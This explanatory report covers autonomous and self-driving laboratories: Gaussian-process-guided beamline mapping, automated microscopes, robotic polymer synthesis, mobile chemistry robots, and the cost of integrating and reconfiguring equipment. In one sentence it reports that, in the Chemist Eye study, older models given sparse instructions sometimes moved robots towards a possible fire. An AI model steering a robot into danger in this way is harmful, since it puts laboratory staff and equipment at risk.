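Marcus Noack of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote gpCAM. It runs the same kind of loop as a Bayesian optimiser, with a Gaussian process as its model, but often to map the whole sample accurately rather than to find a single best point. Noack, Zwart and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gaussian processes for autonomous data acquisition at large-scale synchrotron and neutron facilities* that analysis software first reduces each detector image to one or a few numbers, such as the height of a peak. The model then estimates these numbers for the rest of the sample. The loop can stop automatically once the uncertainty falls below a target.

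The uncertainty depends on how quickly the sample changes from place to place. An early version of the software assumed that the correlation between two points a distance h apart is e^(−ah), and estimated a from the data. If a single measurement is exact and the average value is known, the share of the original variance that remains at distance h is:

Remaining variance = 1 − e^(−2ah)

With a = 0.1 per grid step, 18% of the variance remains one step from a measurement and 86% ten steps away. If neighbouring measurements differ sharply, the fitted a rises, and each measurement gives less information about nearby points.

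In the simplest mode, the software always measures next where the variance is highest. It maps the whole sample coarsely and then fills in the gaps, so a group can stop early and still have a usable map. Researchers can also favour strong signals or a known chemical fingerprint, and they can divide each point's acquisition score by the travel time to that point.

Calculating where to measure next need not delay the instrument. *Autonomous microARPES* (2024) describes mapping the behaviour of electrons in materials. No run exceeded 1,000 points, and fitting the model took less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

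### What a twentyfold saving assumes

Mapping a sample on a grid of 100 by 100 points, at 10 seconds per point, takes 27.8 hours. If 500 well-chosen points give a good enough map, measuring them takes 1.4 hours.

Those 500 points are on average about 4.5 grid steps apart, which is close enough if the property changes gradually over ten steps or more. But a defect that affects only one grid point has a 5% chance of being measured, and one that covers three by three points has at most about a 45% chance. A sharp boundary is easier to find if it runs across much of the sample, because many measurements will fall on each side of it.

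Noack, Yager and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *A Kriging-Based Approach to Autonomous Experimentation with Applications to X-Ray Scattering* that highly localised features are difficult for any search method to find. A full grid avoids this problem only for features larger than the spacing between its points. The software can also miss features in data it has already collected. If it tracks only the height of one peak, an unexpected second peak will not affect which measurements it chooses.

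For a smooth two-dimensional sample, much of the saving comes from measuring fewer points and interpolating between them, rather than from choosing the points cleverly. In their 2019 simulations, Noack and colleagues compared the software with a simple rule of always measuring the middle of the largest gap. The software was usually only slightly better on two-dimensional maps, though its advantage was larger in a three-dimensional test. In 2021 Noack and colleagues conceded that the gain over random points "can be modest". One reason is that they also used a Gaussian process to fill in the map from the random points.

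Choosing where to measure matters more when the interesting regions are small and each measurement is slow. At the Institut Laue-Langevin, a neutron facility in France where a single point can take minutes, gpCAM searched for magnetic excitations in a crystal, favouring strong signals and avoiding slow motor movements. It placed about twice as many measurements in the useful regions as a grid or random points did, although the advantage shrank after about 500 points. The experiment took one night instead of several days.

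The settings matter too. *Active learning-assisted neutron spectroscopy with log-Gaussian processes* (2022) reports that, in simulated neutron experiments, a rival method clearly beat every version of gpCAM tested. But they all used the same acquisition function, and gpCAM might have done better with a different one.

### Polymer films at NSLS-II

One of the 2019 demonstrations used films of block copolymers, which are chain molecules made of two chemically different parts that separate into regular patterns when heated. The researchers had prepared films with different blends, surface coatings and heating temperatures. The software selected a combination of the three, and a sample-changing robot fetched the closest film available. After 20 measurements, the model showed the general trends that appeared in more detail after 96. The system could select only from films the researchers had already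 made.

Doerk, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous discovery of emergent morphologies in directed self-assembly of block copolymer blends*, put all their variations on one piece of silicon, covered with small squares of chemical stripes that guide the polymer's pattern. The distance between stripes increased from 30 to 130 nanometres in one direction across the array, and the stripes became wider in the other. A blend of two block copolymers then formed a film over the array. Each X-ray measurement took two seconds.

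The researchers changed the software's goal during the run. It first explored wherever the model was most uncertain. Next, it maximised this score:

Score = 3s + ms

Here m is the predicted strength of the signal and s is its uncertainty. If two points are equally uncertain but have predicted signals of 1 and 5, their scores are 4s and 8s, so the software chooses the second. For a third goal, the software sent the beam to places where the polymer scattered X-rays differently in different directions, which the researchers considered a sign of interesting structure.

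Using the map, they found three patterns they believe nobody had seen before. The polymer blend naturally repeats every 54 nanometres. Where the stripes were about twice that far apart, wide stripes produced two alternating kinds of line, and narrow ones produced a ladder pattern. At spacings between one and two times the natural distance, the film appeared to form two layers, with slanted lines on top.

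The experiment took about six hours, compared with an estimated month by traditional methods, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *AI Discovers New Nanostructures*. The traditional method is manual electron microscopy, which Doerk and colleagues assume takes 90 seconds per image, 45 times as long as an X-ray measurement. If a month means 20 eight-hour days, the experiment was about 27 times faster, which faster measurement alone could explain. However, in the team's simulations, gpCAM produced a more accurate map than a grid with the same number of points.

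### One loop at two synchrotrons

Koepp, Sochor and colleagues (2026) compare measurement times directly in *Toward Unified Autonomous Scattering Experiments*. They ran the same gpCAM loop at the Advanced Light Source in California and at PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg. The sample in California was a ring of salt left by salt water drying on plastic tape. After 25 random points, the software chose 74 more, and the map took 27.5 minutes. A conventional scan of the same area in quarter-millimetre steps takes about 3 hours 46 minutes.

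That scan has about 3,200 points, so the loop cut the number of points by a factor of 33 but the time by only a factor of eight. Each point took nearly 17 seconds instead of about four, partly because the analysis had to wait for files to reach storage. In the 10,000-point example, the same fourfold slowdown would increase the time from 1.4 hours to 5.6 and reduce the saving from twentyfold to fivefold. Koepp and colleagues plan to stream data directly to the analysis software, and continuous scanning could reduce the time lost to motor movements.

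The sample was also easy. Photographs show the salt clearly, but the software did not have them. A person with a camera view could have concentrated on the ring from the start, and Koepp and colleagues suggest giving such images to future versions of the software.

The reported savings vary widely with the task and the way of counting:

| Test | Measurements, compared with a grid | Time, compared with a grid |
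|---|---|---|
| X-ray mapping at NSLS-II (Noack and colleagues) | One-sixth as many | Not given |
| Infrared map of a mineral sample, replayed from existing data (Noack and colleagues) | About one-fiftieth as many | Not applicable |
| Neutron search (Noack and colleagues) | Twice the share in useful regions | One night instead of several days |
| Salt on tape (Koepp and colleagues) | About one-thirty-third as many | One-eighth |

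### Focus, drift and damage in electron microscopes

An electron microscope needs more attention during a measurement than a typical scattering beamline. Its lenses are electromagnets, so software can focus the microscope by changing their currents. The software takes a series of images at different settings, calculates the sharpness of each and returns to the best setting.

The specimen also drifts, for instance as its holder warms up. At one nanometre a minute, it can move several atomic spacings during a detailed measurement. To correct this, software slides a new image over an earlier one until the two match best, then shifts the beam or stage by the same distance. This can fail if the specimen has a repeating pattern, since several positions may match equally well.

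The microscope can choose a region by taking a low-magnification image, picking out candidates such as particles of a certain size, and zooming in on each. This works well when researchers can describe what they are looking for in advance.

Every image also exposes the specimen to electrons, which can break chemical bonds or knock atoms out of place. The usual measure of exposure is the number of electrons per unit area:

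Dose = beam current × time ÷ (charge of one electron × area)

Zooming in on a square half as wide, with the same current and time, quadruples the dose. Operators working with delicate specimens therefore focus on a neighbouring area and save the exposure for the region they want to study. Damage also undermines the mapping model, which assumes that a measurement leaves the sample unchanged. X-rays can damage samples too, and gpCAM users can penalize measurements for the exposure they add.

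In 2022 Kevin Roccapriore, Sergei Kalinin and Maxim Ziatdinov of Oak Ridge National Laboratory demonstrated a way to get more information from each exposure. Their microscope first took a quick image of the whole region. It then recorded a spectrum at a few points, a slower measurement of the energy that electrons lose in the material. A neural network combined with a Gaussian process learned to predict features of the spectrum from the small patch of image around each point, and used the predictions to choose the next point to measure. A measurement at one point could therefore improve predictions for distant points that looked similar, which a model based only on position would treat as unrelated. The system located plasmons, which are collective oscillations of electrons, in the interior and along the edges of a layered material that the beam easily damages.

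Language-model agents can now operate the microscope as well. Molecular Foundry (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes connecting Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to the controls of a microscope and its detectors. The agent performed tomography, which reconstructs a specimen in three dimensions from images taken at many angles. It tilted the specimen, refocused and took each image with little supervision. It also looked up settings that had worked in earlier experiments, then labelled and uploaded the new data. Automating this long, repetitive procedure saves an operator work, but it is different from deciding which specimen is worth studying.

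The Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics in China has developed Aeye-1. *AI-driven microscope boosts materials science* (Zhang, 2026) calls it fully autonomous and the first AI-driven transmission electron microscope. The Oak Ridge work makes the claim to be first doubtful, unless "first" refers to a more complete system.

### Polybot and PoLARIS

Unlike beamlines and microscopes, which start with a finished sample, Polybot at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago makes its own. It is an SDL for electronic polymers, plastics that conduct electricity or change colour when a voltage is applied. Its equipment includes a robot arm and commercial machines for handling chemicals, and Argonne describes a workflow that runs from mixing ingredients to making, purifying and testing a polymer.

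In one project, Polybot searched for a better way to turn PEDOT:PSS, a well-known conducting polymer, into thin films with high conductivity and few defects. The figures here come from Start Motion Media's *Inside Argonne's AI-Driven Lab* (2025), a secondary account. Seven processing variables made 933,120 possible combinations, and Polybot could test about 100 samples a day, so testing them all would have taken more than 25 years. The best recipe also worked on a film of 100 square centimetres, with an average conductivity above 4,500 siemens per centimetre, among the highest reported for this polymer.

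Argonne has since added a program that monitors how well the learning algorithms are doing during a campaign and adjusts them (Argonne National Laboratory, *Argonne-led AI “Adviser” Accelerates Robotic Design of Advanced Electronic Materials*, 2026).

The PoLARIS project, which Argonne and the University of Chicago announced in 2026, will connect Polybot to other laboratories and make them available to outside researchers as a cloud lab. Dailing reports in *Remotely operated, robotic lab receives $20 million National Science Foundation grant* that PoLARIS will have more than 20 automated stations in five laboratories, including Argonne's synchrotron, the Advanced Photon Source. The team expects its first complete autonomous experiments within 18 months and outside users by the end of the second year. Once fully running, PoLARIS is supposed to complete 100 to 300 experiments a day.

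In Automation World's *'AI As Part Of The Brain'*, Jie Xu, one of the project's leaders, gave an example of how the system would work. A researcher would ask for a polymer that switches to a particular colour. One platform would make candidates, another would turn them into films, and others would test them. Selected samples could then go to the synchrotron for X-ray measurements. Polybot has already demonstrated parts of this sequence, but the connected system is still a plan.

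### From a queue for beam time to a queue for samples

If measuring becomes fast enough, making samples may become the bottleneck. Doerk and colleagues' X-ray experiment took six hours at the beamline, but the sample took longer to make. People first coated the silicon, drew the stripes with an electron beam, etched them and applied the polymer. The film then spent about 18 hours in a vacuum oven. Finally, the researchers converted the pattern into a mineral copy that would scatter X-rays strongly.

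Electron microscopy has a similar problem, because many materials must first be thinned until electrons can pass through. Thinning is delicate, and a poor specimen can waste a microscope session. People usually mount the samples, though robots exchange them at some beamlines. Someone also has to calibrate the instrument and realign it if a fault shifts the beam or detector. Koepp and colleagues used a reference sample and separate software to find the detector's exact position before starting their loop in California. They note that autonomous experiments move much of the effort to the beginning, when experts choose what the software should measure and within what limits.

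After the X-ray measurements, Doerk and colleagues still had to interpret the results. The X-ray map showed them where to look, but they worked out the ladder's shape from electron microscope images, including tilted views and cross-sections, and checked their explanation with simulations.

By a rough calculation, a beamline working at the California test's pace of 17 seconds a point could take about 5,000 measurements a day. Even if PoLARIS made 300 samples a day, measuring each of them once would take less than an hour and a half of beam time, not counting the time to change samples.

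Putting many samples on one surface reduces the mismatch without a faster robot. Toth, Osuji and colleagues (2020), in *High-throughput morphology mapping of self-assembling ternary polymer blends*, sprayed gradually changing mixtures of three polymers onto a single wafer, which avoided making each blend separately. But a flat surface has only two directions along which samples can vary. Doerk and colleagues varied the spacing and width of the stripes, and their simulations suggest that film thickness matters too. Exploring thickness as well would take more wafers or a more complicated design.

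Faster measurement can also reduce wasted samples. Doerk told Brookhaven National Laboratory that his team had spent years making polymer films, imaging them at arbitrary places and puzzling over the results. One day of autonomous measurement revealed flaws in how they were making the samples, which they corrected in the next batch.

The objection is therefore strongest for a group that makes samples slowly and already has an instrument to itself. At an oversubscribed synchrotron, the hours one group saves can go to another that would otherwise have been turned away. NSLS-II could have met all the demand it recorded in 2024 if every experiment had needed about 60% less time. However, many experiments are not maps, and shorter experiments would probably attract more applicants.

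The Brookhaven team wants software to decide what to make as well as where to measure. Kevin Yager, one of its leaders, said in 2021 that this would require very fast decisions and special chambers in which a material forms while the X-ray beam measures it.

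## Mobile robots in ordinary laboratories: the more general alternative

The A-Lab's arms and a synchrotron's sample changer can reach only the equipment that engineers have arranged around them. Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool instead put a robot arm on wheels so it could drive between separate instruments, many of them standard models that chemists use by hand. Cooper told Chemistry World that adding an instrument to a hardwired system can take a year, and that it might make more sense to "automate the researcher rather than the instruments".

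Such a robot is more general than a work cell because it can serve any instrument it can drive to and reach. But it is not a general-purpose robot, since people have to program its movements at each station.

### Navigation by laser and touch

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, a seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper on a wheeled base. Laser scanners on the base measure the distance to benches and other large objects, and software compares these distances with a stored map of the room. In a working laboratory, this brought the robot to within 10 mm of its target, but placing a vial in a holder requires accuracy of about 0.5 mm.

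The group therefore fixed black cubes to the benches as reference points. When the robot arrives at a station, its gripper touches the cube three times on top, twice on one side and once on another. These six contacts give the cube's position to within 0.12 mm, along with its angle, and the robot adjusts its programmed movements to match. The robot doesn't need a camera for this, so it can work in the dark, which is useful for reactions driven by light.

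The robot shares the room with people, so the group limited its base to 0.3 metres per second, about a fifth of walking pace. The arm slows to 0.1 metres per second near equipment.

### An eight-day search for a better photocatalyst

The robot's first published task was to find mixtures that produce more hydrogen from water under light. The recipe had ten variables, and a Bayesian optimiser chose which mixtures to try. The robot took 16 vials at a time to a machine that weighed out the solid catalyst, then to pumps that added liquids, and then to a machine that filled the vials with nitrogen and capped them. After the vials had sat under lamps, it carried them to a gas chromatograph, which measured the hydrogen.

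The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the initial ones. The University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?* reports that the robot worked for 172 of those 192 hours. When chemists tested the best mixture by hand under simulated sunlight, it produced hydrogen 5.6 times as fast as a control mixture.

Burger and colleagues also compared the time needed for 1,000 such experiments. The robot's total time below follows from its average of 6.2 batches a day:

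| Method | Researcher's time | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, two experiments a day | 500 days | 700 days |
| Semi-automated, 100 experiments a day | 5 days | 12 days |
| Mobile robot, about 99 experiments a day | Half a day, plus restocking | About 10 days |

The paper describes the robot as 500 to 1,000 times faster than manual work, but this figure counts only the researcher's time. In total time, the robot is barely faster than the group's earlier semi-automated method. Its main advantages are that nobody has to set up a new batch each day, and that the optimiser can learn from batches of 16 instead of 100.

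A faster robot would have done little to speed up the experiments. The chromatograph took 232 minutes per batch, while dispensing and illumination together took 184 minutes. During 50 days of earlier tests, the robot was active only a third of the time.

The group spent about two years setting up the system. It built its own pumps and lamp station, and had a capping machine made because no commercial one could do the job. During testing in 2019, the group reduced errors from 1.5% of samples to about 0.5%. The robot caused only three errors in 5,201 samples. By the end, the most common source of error was the machine that weighed the solids.

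### Two robots and a pass-or-fail rule

Hydrogen output is a single number, which makes it easy to optimise. In *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024) studied reactions that can give several products. A commercial synthesiser ran the reactions and took samples. One robot carried samples to a mass spectrometer, and another carried them to an NMR machine for information about the molecules' structure. The group added motors to the synthesiser's door but made no other physical changes to the instruments, so people could use them between measurements.

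Software graded each result as a pass or a fail, using criteria that chemists had set beforehand. In an experiment with drug-like molecules, the NMR result passed if it differed enough from the combined spectra of the starting materials. The mass spectrometry result passed if the expected product was among the main peaks. A reaction had to pass both checks before the system repeated it on a larger scale and used its product in further reactions.

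Five of the six initial reactions passed. Over almost four days, the system then made six of the more complex molecules it was aiming for. It also made a molecule that had unexpectedly closed into a ring. The software missed this because the molecule had the same mass as the intended product, and the software was checking only mass at that stage, since the NMR spectra had become too crowded. A chemist spotted the mistake in the NMR data.

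In a second test, the system tried 18 combinations of ingredients that might assemble themselves around metal ions. Two passed both the NMR and mass tests and turned out to be known structures. The system made each six more times, then checked whether they could hold any of six smaller molecules. One structure, a cage, held three of them. Another sample had a promising NMR spectrum but failed the mass test, and chemists have not been able to identify it. Requiring a sample to pass both tests reduces false alarms, but it can also make the system abandon something new.

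In the published *Peer Review File*, two referees questioned the need for a second robot, and one noted that the robots seemed idle most of the time. The group responded by designing a gripper and sample racks that let one robot do both jobs. All three referees also questioned how autonomous the system was, since people had chosen the reactions and written the rules. The group replied that the software did decide which reactions to pursue, but agreed that this was not closed-loop optimisation. Even this limited system took more than a year to develop and debug.

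### Paracetamol in a one-litre reactor

Process chemists adapt a laboratory recipe for manufacturing. In the later stages they use reactors of half a litre to five litres, each of which can fill a fume hood, so they cannot test 96 versions in a microplate. *A mobile robotic process chemist* (Brass, Veeramani and colleagues, 2026) describes using a mobile robot to make paracetamol in a one-litre reactor. The robot added powder, carried samples across the laboratory for analysis, moved the filter funnels and weighed the product. It also sampled the rinse water so that software could check that the reactor was clean.

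The system completed three runs in just under 21 hours, or about seven hours each, while a chemist needed three hours per run. Its yields were about 57%, compared with 60% for a chemist following the same procedure.

Brass and colleagues nevertheless estimate that one robot could do 12 times as many reactions a week as one chemist. Running day and night, it could complete 24 a week in one reactor, compared with a chemist's ten. It was busy only 20% of the time, so they suggest it could serve five reactors and complete 120. Working nights and weekends accounts for a factor of 2.4, and the other factor of five comes from giving the robot five reactors and the chemist one. They acknowledge that the present system could not do this reliably, because it cannot detect when it has put something down in slightly the wrong place.

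The group also had to modify equipment designed for people. They motorised a valve, gave the fume hood a handle that fitted the gripper, and made a new vial holder with more space between the caps. A chemist loaded the powder, vials and clean funnels before the runs. The shelves held three funnels, one for each run, so a longer campaign would need more storage or someone to restock the shelves.

### Fixed positions and visual checks

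The Liverpool robots mostly handle standard containers in known positions, as Adam's arms did with microplates, so they can repeat a tested movement thousands of times. Burger and colleagues had never seen their gripper fail to grasp an object, so their software checked only for failed placements. But people must first put everything in the right place, and a small displacement can ruin the next step.

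Cameras can relax both requirements. Brass and colleagues' robot located its stations from printed markers, with an accuracy of 0.41 mm. This is less precise than touching a cube, but the robot only needs to see the marker, which helps in a crowded fume hood.

The Liverpool group has also tested a system that lets its robots check their work, described in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*. After a movement, the robot takes a picture, and a vision-language model (a language model that can also interpret images) checks whether a door is open or a sample plate is in place. If the plate is slightly out of place, the robot can correct it. LIRA located stations ten times as fast as the earlier method, with similar accuracy. In one workflow it reduced the arm's working time by 34%, even though it added 13 inspections. The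 test covered only the handling steps, not a complete closed loop.

Checking every movement with a large model can be slow. *BioMARS* (2025) describes a robotic system for biology experiments that uses a small, fast network to compare camera images with pictures of each step done correctly. A vision-language model examines only the images that look wrong.

Models without special training may miss many faults. In *LabRobFail* (2026), a test of how well models recognise robot failures in chemistry laboratories, four small open models were 47% to 60% accurate at judging whether something had gone wrong, and much worse at identifying when. The best current models are far more capable and would probably score higher. Giving a model more information also helps. In *Chemist Eye* (2025), two older models sometimes moved robots towards a possible fire when their instructions lacked context, but with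 fuller instructions they moved the robots to safety in at least nine of ten attempts.

### Learned manipulation and humanoids in 2026

Visual checks can correct a programmed movement, but someone still has to program it. A vision-language-action model instead turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. It learns mostly from recordings of people controlling robots.

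The best results on laboratory tasks come from *VLA-Precision* (Su, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The robots first learned from demonstrations, then practised on the real equipment while a person corrected their mistakes. On nine high-precision chemistry handling tasks, they succeeded 98.3% of the time and took 27.6 seconds on average. Training took about 46 minutes per task.

That success rate is high for one task but low for a long experiment. If failures are independent, a robot has a 71% chance of completing 20 such tasks in a row. The 2020 photocatalyst search involved 4,816 vial transfers, and about 82 of them would have failed at that success rate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned movements, because the Liverpool robot's vials were always in prepared positions.

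Success rates are lower when the positions of objects vary more. *LabVLA* (2026) reports tests in which a real robot arm shook and poured liquids, operated a magnetic stirrer and handled a funnel. It learned each task from 50 demonstrations, with the objects placed at random within a five-centimetre square. On a cluttered bench, it succeeded 80% of the time with objects inside the practised area and 74% with objects outside it. A rival model did slightly better.

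A robot with some learned movements has also completed a full chemistry campaign. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with two arms and a camera-equipped head on a wheeled base, close to a humanoid without legs. It helped search for better conditions for removing a dye from water with an electric current. One arm handled the pH probe, and the other cleaned and placed the electrode. Separate software operated the instruments, in some cases by clicking on their control screens.

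The system ran 15 rounds in about 45 hours, and the share of light passing through the treated water rose from 82% to 99.7%. Most of the gain came in the final round, so the evidence for it is a single run. Chen and colleagues estimate that a manual campaign would take two researchers about 30 days, but they assume a more thorough search with repeated measurements. At three hours a round, one person could run the same 15 rounds in about a week and a half of normal working days. The robot also inserted the electrode with its rack in three different positions, but that is too few trials to show how often it would fail.

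Some researchers give the robot a set of reliable basic movements and let a language model combine them. In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with a single arm that poured solutions and adjusted their acidity. Software checked each action before the arm carried it out. Notes from earlier runs reduced the time needed to reach the right acidity by 48%. Wang and colleagues argue that fully learned movements require expensive data for each laboratory and have physical effects that are hard to predict.

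Robots still have difficulty handling small or delicate objects. In simulated biology tasks in *Pipette* (2026), they had trouble grasping small objects, placing them precisely and keeping steady contact. Chen and colleagues made interchangeable fingertips for tubes, electrodes and beakers because no single gripper handled them all well. Robots are doing better with some sturdier objects outside the laboratory. *CogACT2* (2026) reports that AgiBot's G2, a wheeled humanoid, succeeded every time at unloading laundry and 86.7% of the time at loading workpieces.

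Company demonstrations of humanoids are weaker evidence than these experiments. A video can show that a robot poured from a beaker once, but not how often it fails or whether someone had to reset the scene. Laboratory staff need to know both before they can leave a robot to work alone overnight.

### A robot that uses human equipment or a machine for each task

A mobile robot lets a laboratory automate its work without rebuilding each instrument, and people can keep using the instruments. This is especially valuable for expensive equipment. The analytical instrument in the paracetamol study cost more than either the robot or the reactor, so it makes sense for several reactors to share one. Adding equipment can also be simpler. Dai and colleagues added a commercial photoreactor as another stop on the robot's route, which let them run light-driven reactions that their synthesiser could not.

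Dedicated machines are much better at fast, repetitive work. A liquid handler with 384 tips can fill a whole microplate in the time a mobile robot takes to move a few vials. Dedicated machines are also easier to validate, because engineers can test one fixed movement many times under the conditions in which it will run. A learned movement may work in testing but fail when the lighting or the glassware changes. Equipment made for people can also be hard for a robot to operate. The 2020 robot's chromatograph had no suitable software interface, so the group simulated mouse clicks and had the robot press a button on the machine.

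The better choice depends largely on how much handling an experiment needs. A slow robot causes little delay when a reaction or measurement takes hours, but it would be the bottleneck in an experiment that consists of thousands of small transfers. The Liverpool systems already combine the two approaches, with dedicated machines for weighing, dispensing and synthesis and a mobile robot to carry things between them. Ginkgo instead uses carts that run on a track, which works well because nearly everything travels in microplates. Cooper's group has also built a stationary robot that carries out chemistry inside a single fume hood, described in *RobInHood* (Longley, Munguia-Galeano and colleagues, 2026).

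More dexterous robots could be most useful for the irregular jobs that people still do around these machines, such as restocking chemicals, replacing funnels and cleaning up spills. Each job may be too rare to justify its own machine, and many can wait a few minutes for a slow robot. But these jobs involve the varied objects and unexpected situations that learned manipulation handles least reliably.

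## The labour of building and changing an automated laboratory

Integration labour is the human work of connecting instruments, software and sample transport into one working system. Reconfiguration labour is the work of changing an automated laboratory so that it can run a kind of experiment it was not built for. A chemist can often use a new instrument after a short lesson, but engineers have to fit the same instrument into a work cell before robots can use it.

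### From device drivers to maintenance

To add a plate reader to a work cell that has a liquid handler and a robot arm, a laboratory first needs a driver, a program that turns a request such as "measure this plate" into messages the instrument responds to. Drivers are easiest to write for instruments with an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands that other programs can send. Canty and colleagues report that few manufacturers readily provide an API, and that many APIs are poorly documented or have restrictive licences. Research groups then write their own drivers, often repeating each other's work.

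Two instruments on the same bench can differ a great deal in how they are controlled. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers could control an electrical meter through widely available software libraries, but a motorised stage used a more specialised protocol. Some drivers have to send commands through another program. The thin-film machine in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) runs on LabVIEW, so the researchers' Python interface sends commands to LabVIEW over a network connection.

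The arm also has to pick up the plate and set it down accurately in the reader. Standard microplates make this easier, but one of Bai and colleagues' laboratories in Toronto still needed custom plate holders at five places, including the liquid handler, the shaker and the machine that seals the plates.

An engineer then programs a route that keeps the plate level and clear of other equipment. Transport can take up much of the running time. In *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023), one colour-mixing run lasted 8 hours 12 minutes without human help, and moving samples took 3 hours 2 minutes of that time.

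Scheduling software has to fit the new step around the others. If each plate must reach the reader ten minutes after mixing, the scheduler can't start mixing a plate that would be due at the reader while another plate is still in it.

Manufacturers may use proprietary data formats, so software also has to extract the numbers from the results, convert their units and match them to the right samples. Canty and colleagues add that commercial instruments often don't record surrounding conditions such as temperature and humidity.

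To calibrate the equipment, staff check the arm's positions and measure samples with known values. They may also have to show that the new reader agrees with the laboratory's previous instrument. In *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, a survey of materials researchers, Hung, Yager and colleagues (2024) warn that developing and calibrating new equipment sometimes becomes "an insurmountable time sink".

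Engineers must also decide what the system does when something fails. The software in Müller and colleagues' *La Agente Óptima* restarts a campaign automatically after most unexpected faults, such as a lost connection, but not after an impossible recipe or a programming error, because these would recur. If the same fault happens twice in a row, the software requests human help. It saves the fault count to disk so that restarting the server cannot reset the count and start the robot again.

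Validation means checking that the experiment worked. Besides transfers that a liquid handler wrongly logs as complete, *AEGIS* (2026) warns of protocols that are valid code but wrong for the biological test. In a closed loop, the optimiser then learns from false results. According to Canty and colleagues, only a fraction of SDLs include repeated validation experiments, and the field has no standard for them.

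Finally, parts wear out and software becomes outdated. A new operating system or an update to one library can break a driver that had worked for years. Canty and colleagues point out that academic grants rarely suit long-term upkeep.

### Why a new kind of experiment reopens the work

How much of this work a laboratory has to repeat depends on what changes. The table gives typical cases:

| Change to the experiment | Work it reopens |
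|---|---|
| New proportions of the same liquids | Usually none |
| A thicker or more volatile liquid | Calibration, validation |
| A different container | Grippers, transport, calibration, error recovery, validation |
| A new instrument | All of it, from driver to maintenance |

Ginkgo's cloud lab could test tens of thousands of GPT-5's recipes on protocols its staff had already written, because nearly all the changes were of the first kind. Qin and colleagues' colour testbed ran six four-hour campaigns without intervention for the same reason. They caution that this does not show their set-up would work with other techniques or materials. Their robot handled only thin liquids, and their reader measured only three wavelengths.

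The jobs also depend on one another. A taller plate may need a new grip, which changes the arm's route and may lengthen the transfer enough to disrupt the schedule. Engineers can avoid some of this by leaving spare room and time in the design, but a system tuned closely to one experiment will run it faster. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) warns that SDLs can be brittle and too closely fitted to a single application.

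### Interface standards and orchestration software

SiLA 2 (Standardization in Lab Automation) is a standard format for describing what an instrument can do. The description lists the commands the instrument accepts and the properties it reports, with the type of data each uses. Software can read the list, send commands and follow the instrument's status without a custom driver. If the manufacturer does not support SiLA 2, someone has to write an adapter, which is a kind of driver.

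Orchestration software works one level up. In ChemOS 2.0 and NIMS OS, researchers program the whole loop, including which experiments to run, how to choose the next one and when to stop. IvoryOS provides a web interface for SDLs whose instruments already run from Python.

These tools make it easier to replace one device with another of the same type, but Zhang and colleagues note that engineers still have to test the replacement's calibration, response time and physical limits. A plate reader from another manufacturer may accept the same "open" command as the original but extend its drawer 20 millimetres further and hit the arm.

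Many laboratories don't use the tools. Canty and colleagues found that the groups that had adopted SiLA 2, Bluesky and similar software were mainly those with the most complex SDLs. Less experienced groups find these general systems hard to learn and slow to apply to a particular experiment. Experienced groups can find the updates burdensome and may write their own system, which other laboratories cannot easily use.

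### What the people who build these systems report

Hung and colleagues received 102 responses to a survey in spring 2023, 65 of them from people who do experiments. Asked which step limited the pace of research, respondents gave answers ranging from preparing samples to assembling batteries. Several named integration, including "compatibility between different instruments". In interviews, experts said that operations such as heating and mixing are often simple to automate, but that linking them is the hard part.

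Of the respondents, 64% wanted to automate the step that limited them. Some of the others said the real delay was outside the laboratory, or that a task that is easy for a person, such as preparing material, would be hard for a robot.

The survey probably over-represents people who already know about automation because the team recruited through its collaborators and social media, a limitation that the supplement to *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* acknowledges. It also predates capable coding agents and included no questions about what a system cost or how many people built it.

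Liverpool's first mobile robot took about two years to set up, and the A-Lab took eleven people a little over a year. Staff are still on call afterwards. At the A-Lab, for example, graduate students get messages from the system at night.

Canty and colleagues divide the staff into developers, technicians and users. Developers are the hardest to find, because they need to know both robotics and the pitfalls of a particular science, and universities usually teach the two in separate departments. Funders mostly pay for scientific results, and students find it harder to earn a doctorate for building a tool than for using one. Both pressures encourage groups to build systems just good enough for the next paper.

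Companies have more money but similar problems. Benchling, which sells laboratory software, surveyed biopharma companies in 2024. Only 37% of respondents at small companies said that more than 60% of their instruments were connected, according to R&D World.

### When automation pays for itself

A calculation with invented prices shows why the rate of change matters so much. Suppose a system costs $1 million to build, and an experiment costs $100 by hand and $20 on the machine. Each automated experiment saves $80, so the system pays for itself after 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 12,500 experiments.

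Now suppose the protocol changes every 1,000 experiments and each change costs $50,000. That adds $50 to the cost of every experiment and leaves a saving of only $30, so it takes about 33,300 experiments to recover the million dollars. In general:

Experiments to break even = F ÷ (m − a − R/k)

F is the cost of building the system, m and a are the costs of a manual and an automated experiment, R is the cost of each change, and k is the number of experiments between changes. If the cost of changes per experiment, R/k, is as large as the saving per experiment, m − a, the changes use up the whole saving. With these prices, R is 50,000 and m − a is 80, so this happens when k is 50,000 ÷ 80 = 625 experiments.

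| Experiments between changes | Experiments to break even |
|---|---|
| No changes | 12,500 |
| 5,000 | about 14,300 |
| 1,000 | about 33,300 |
| 700 | about 116,700 |
| 625 or fewer | never |

Changing the protocol adds little labour per experiment if a laboratory does it every 5,000 experiments, but a laboratory that does it every 700 may never run enough experiments to recover that labour. Idle time matters too. At 100 experiments a day, 33,300 experiments take 11 months, but at the four or five a day that the A-Lab averaged over 18 months, they would take about 20 years.

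The calculation leaves out the value of getting results sooner and of experiments that nobody could do by hand. It also leaves out the time people need to learn a new manual procedure, so R should include only the labour of changing the machines beyond that learning time.

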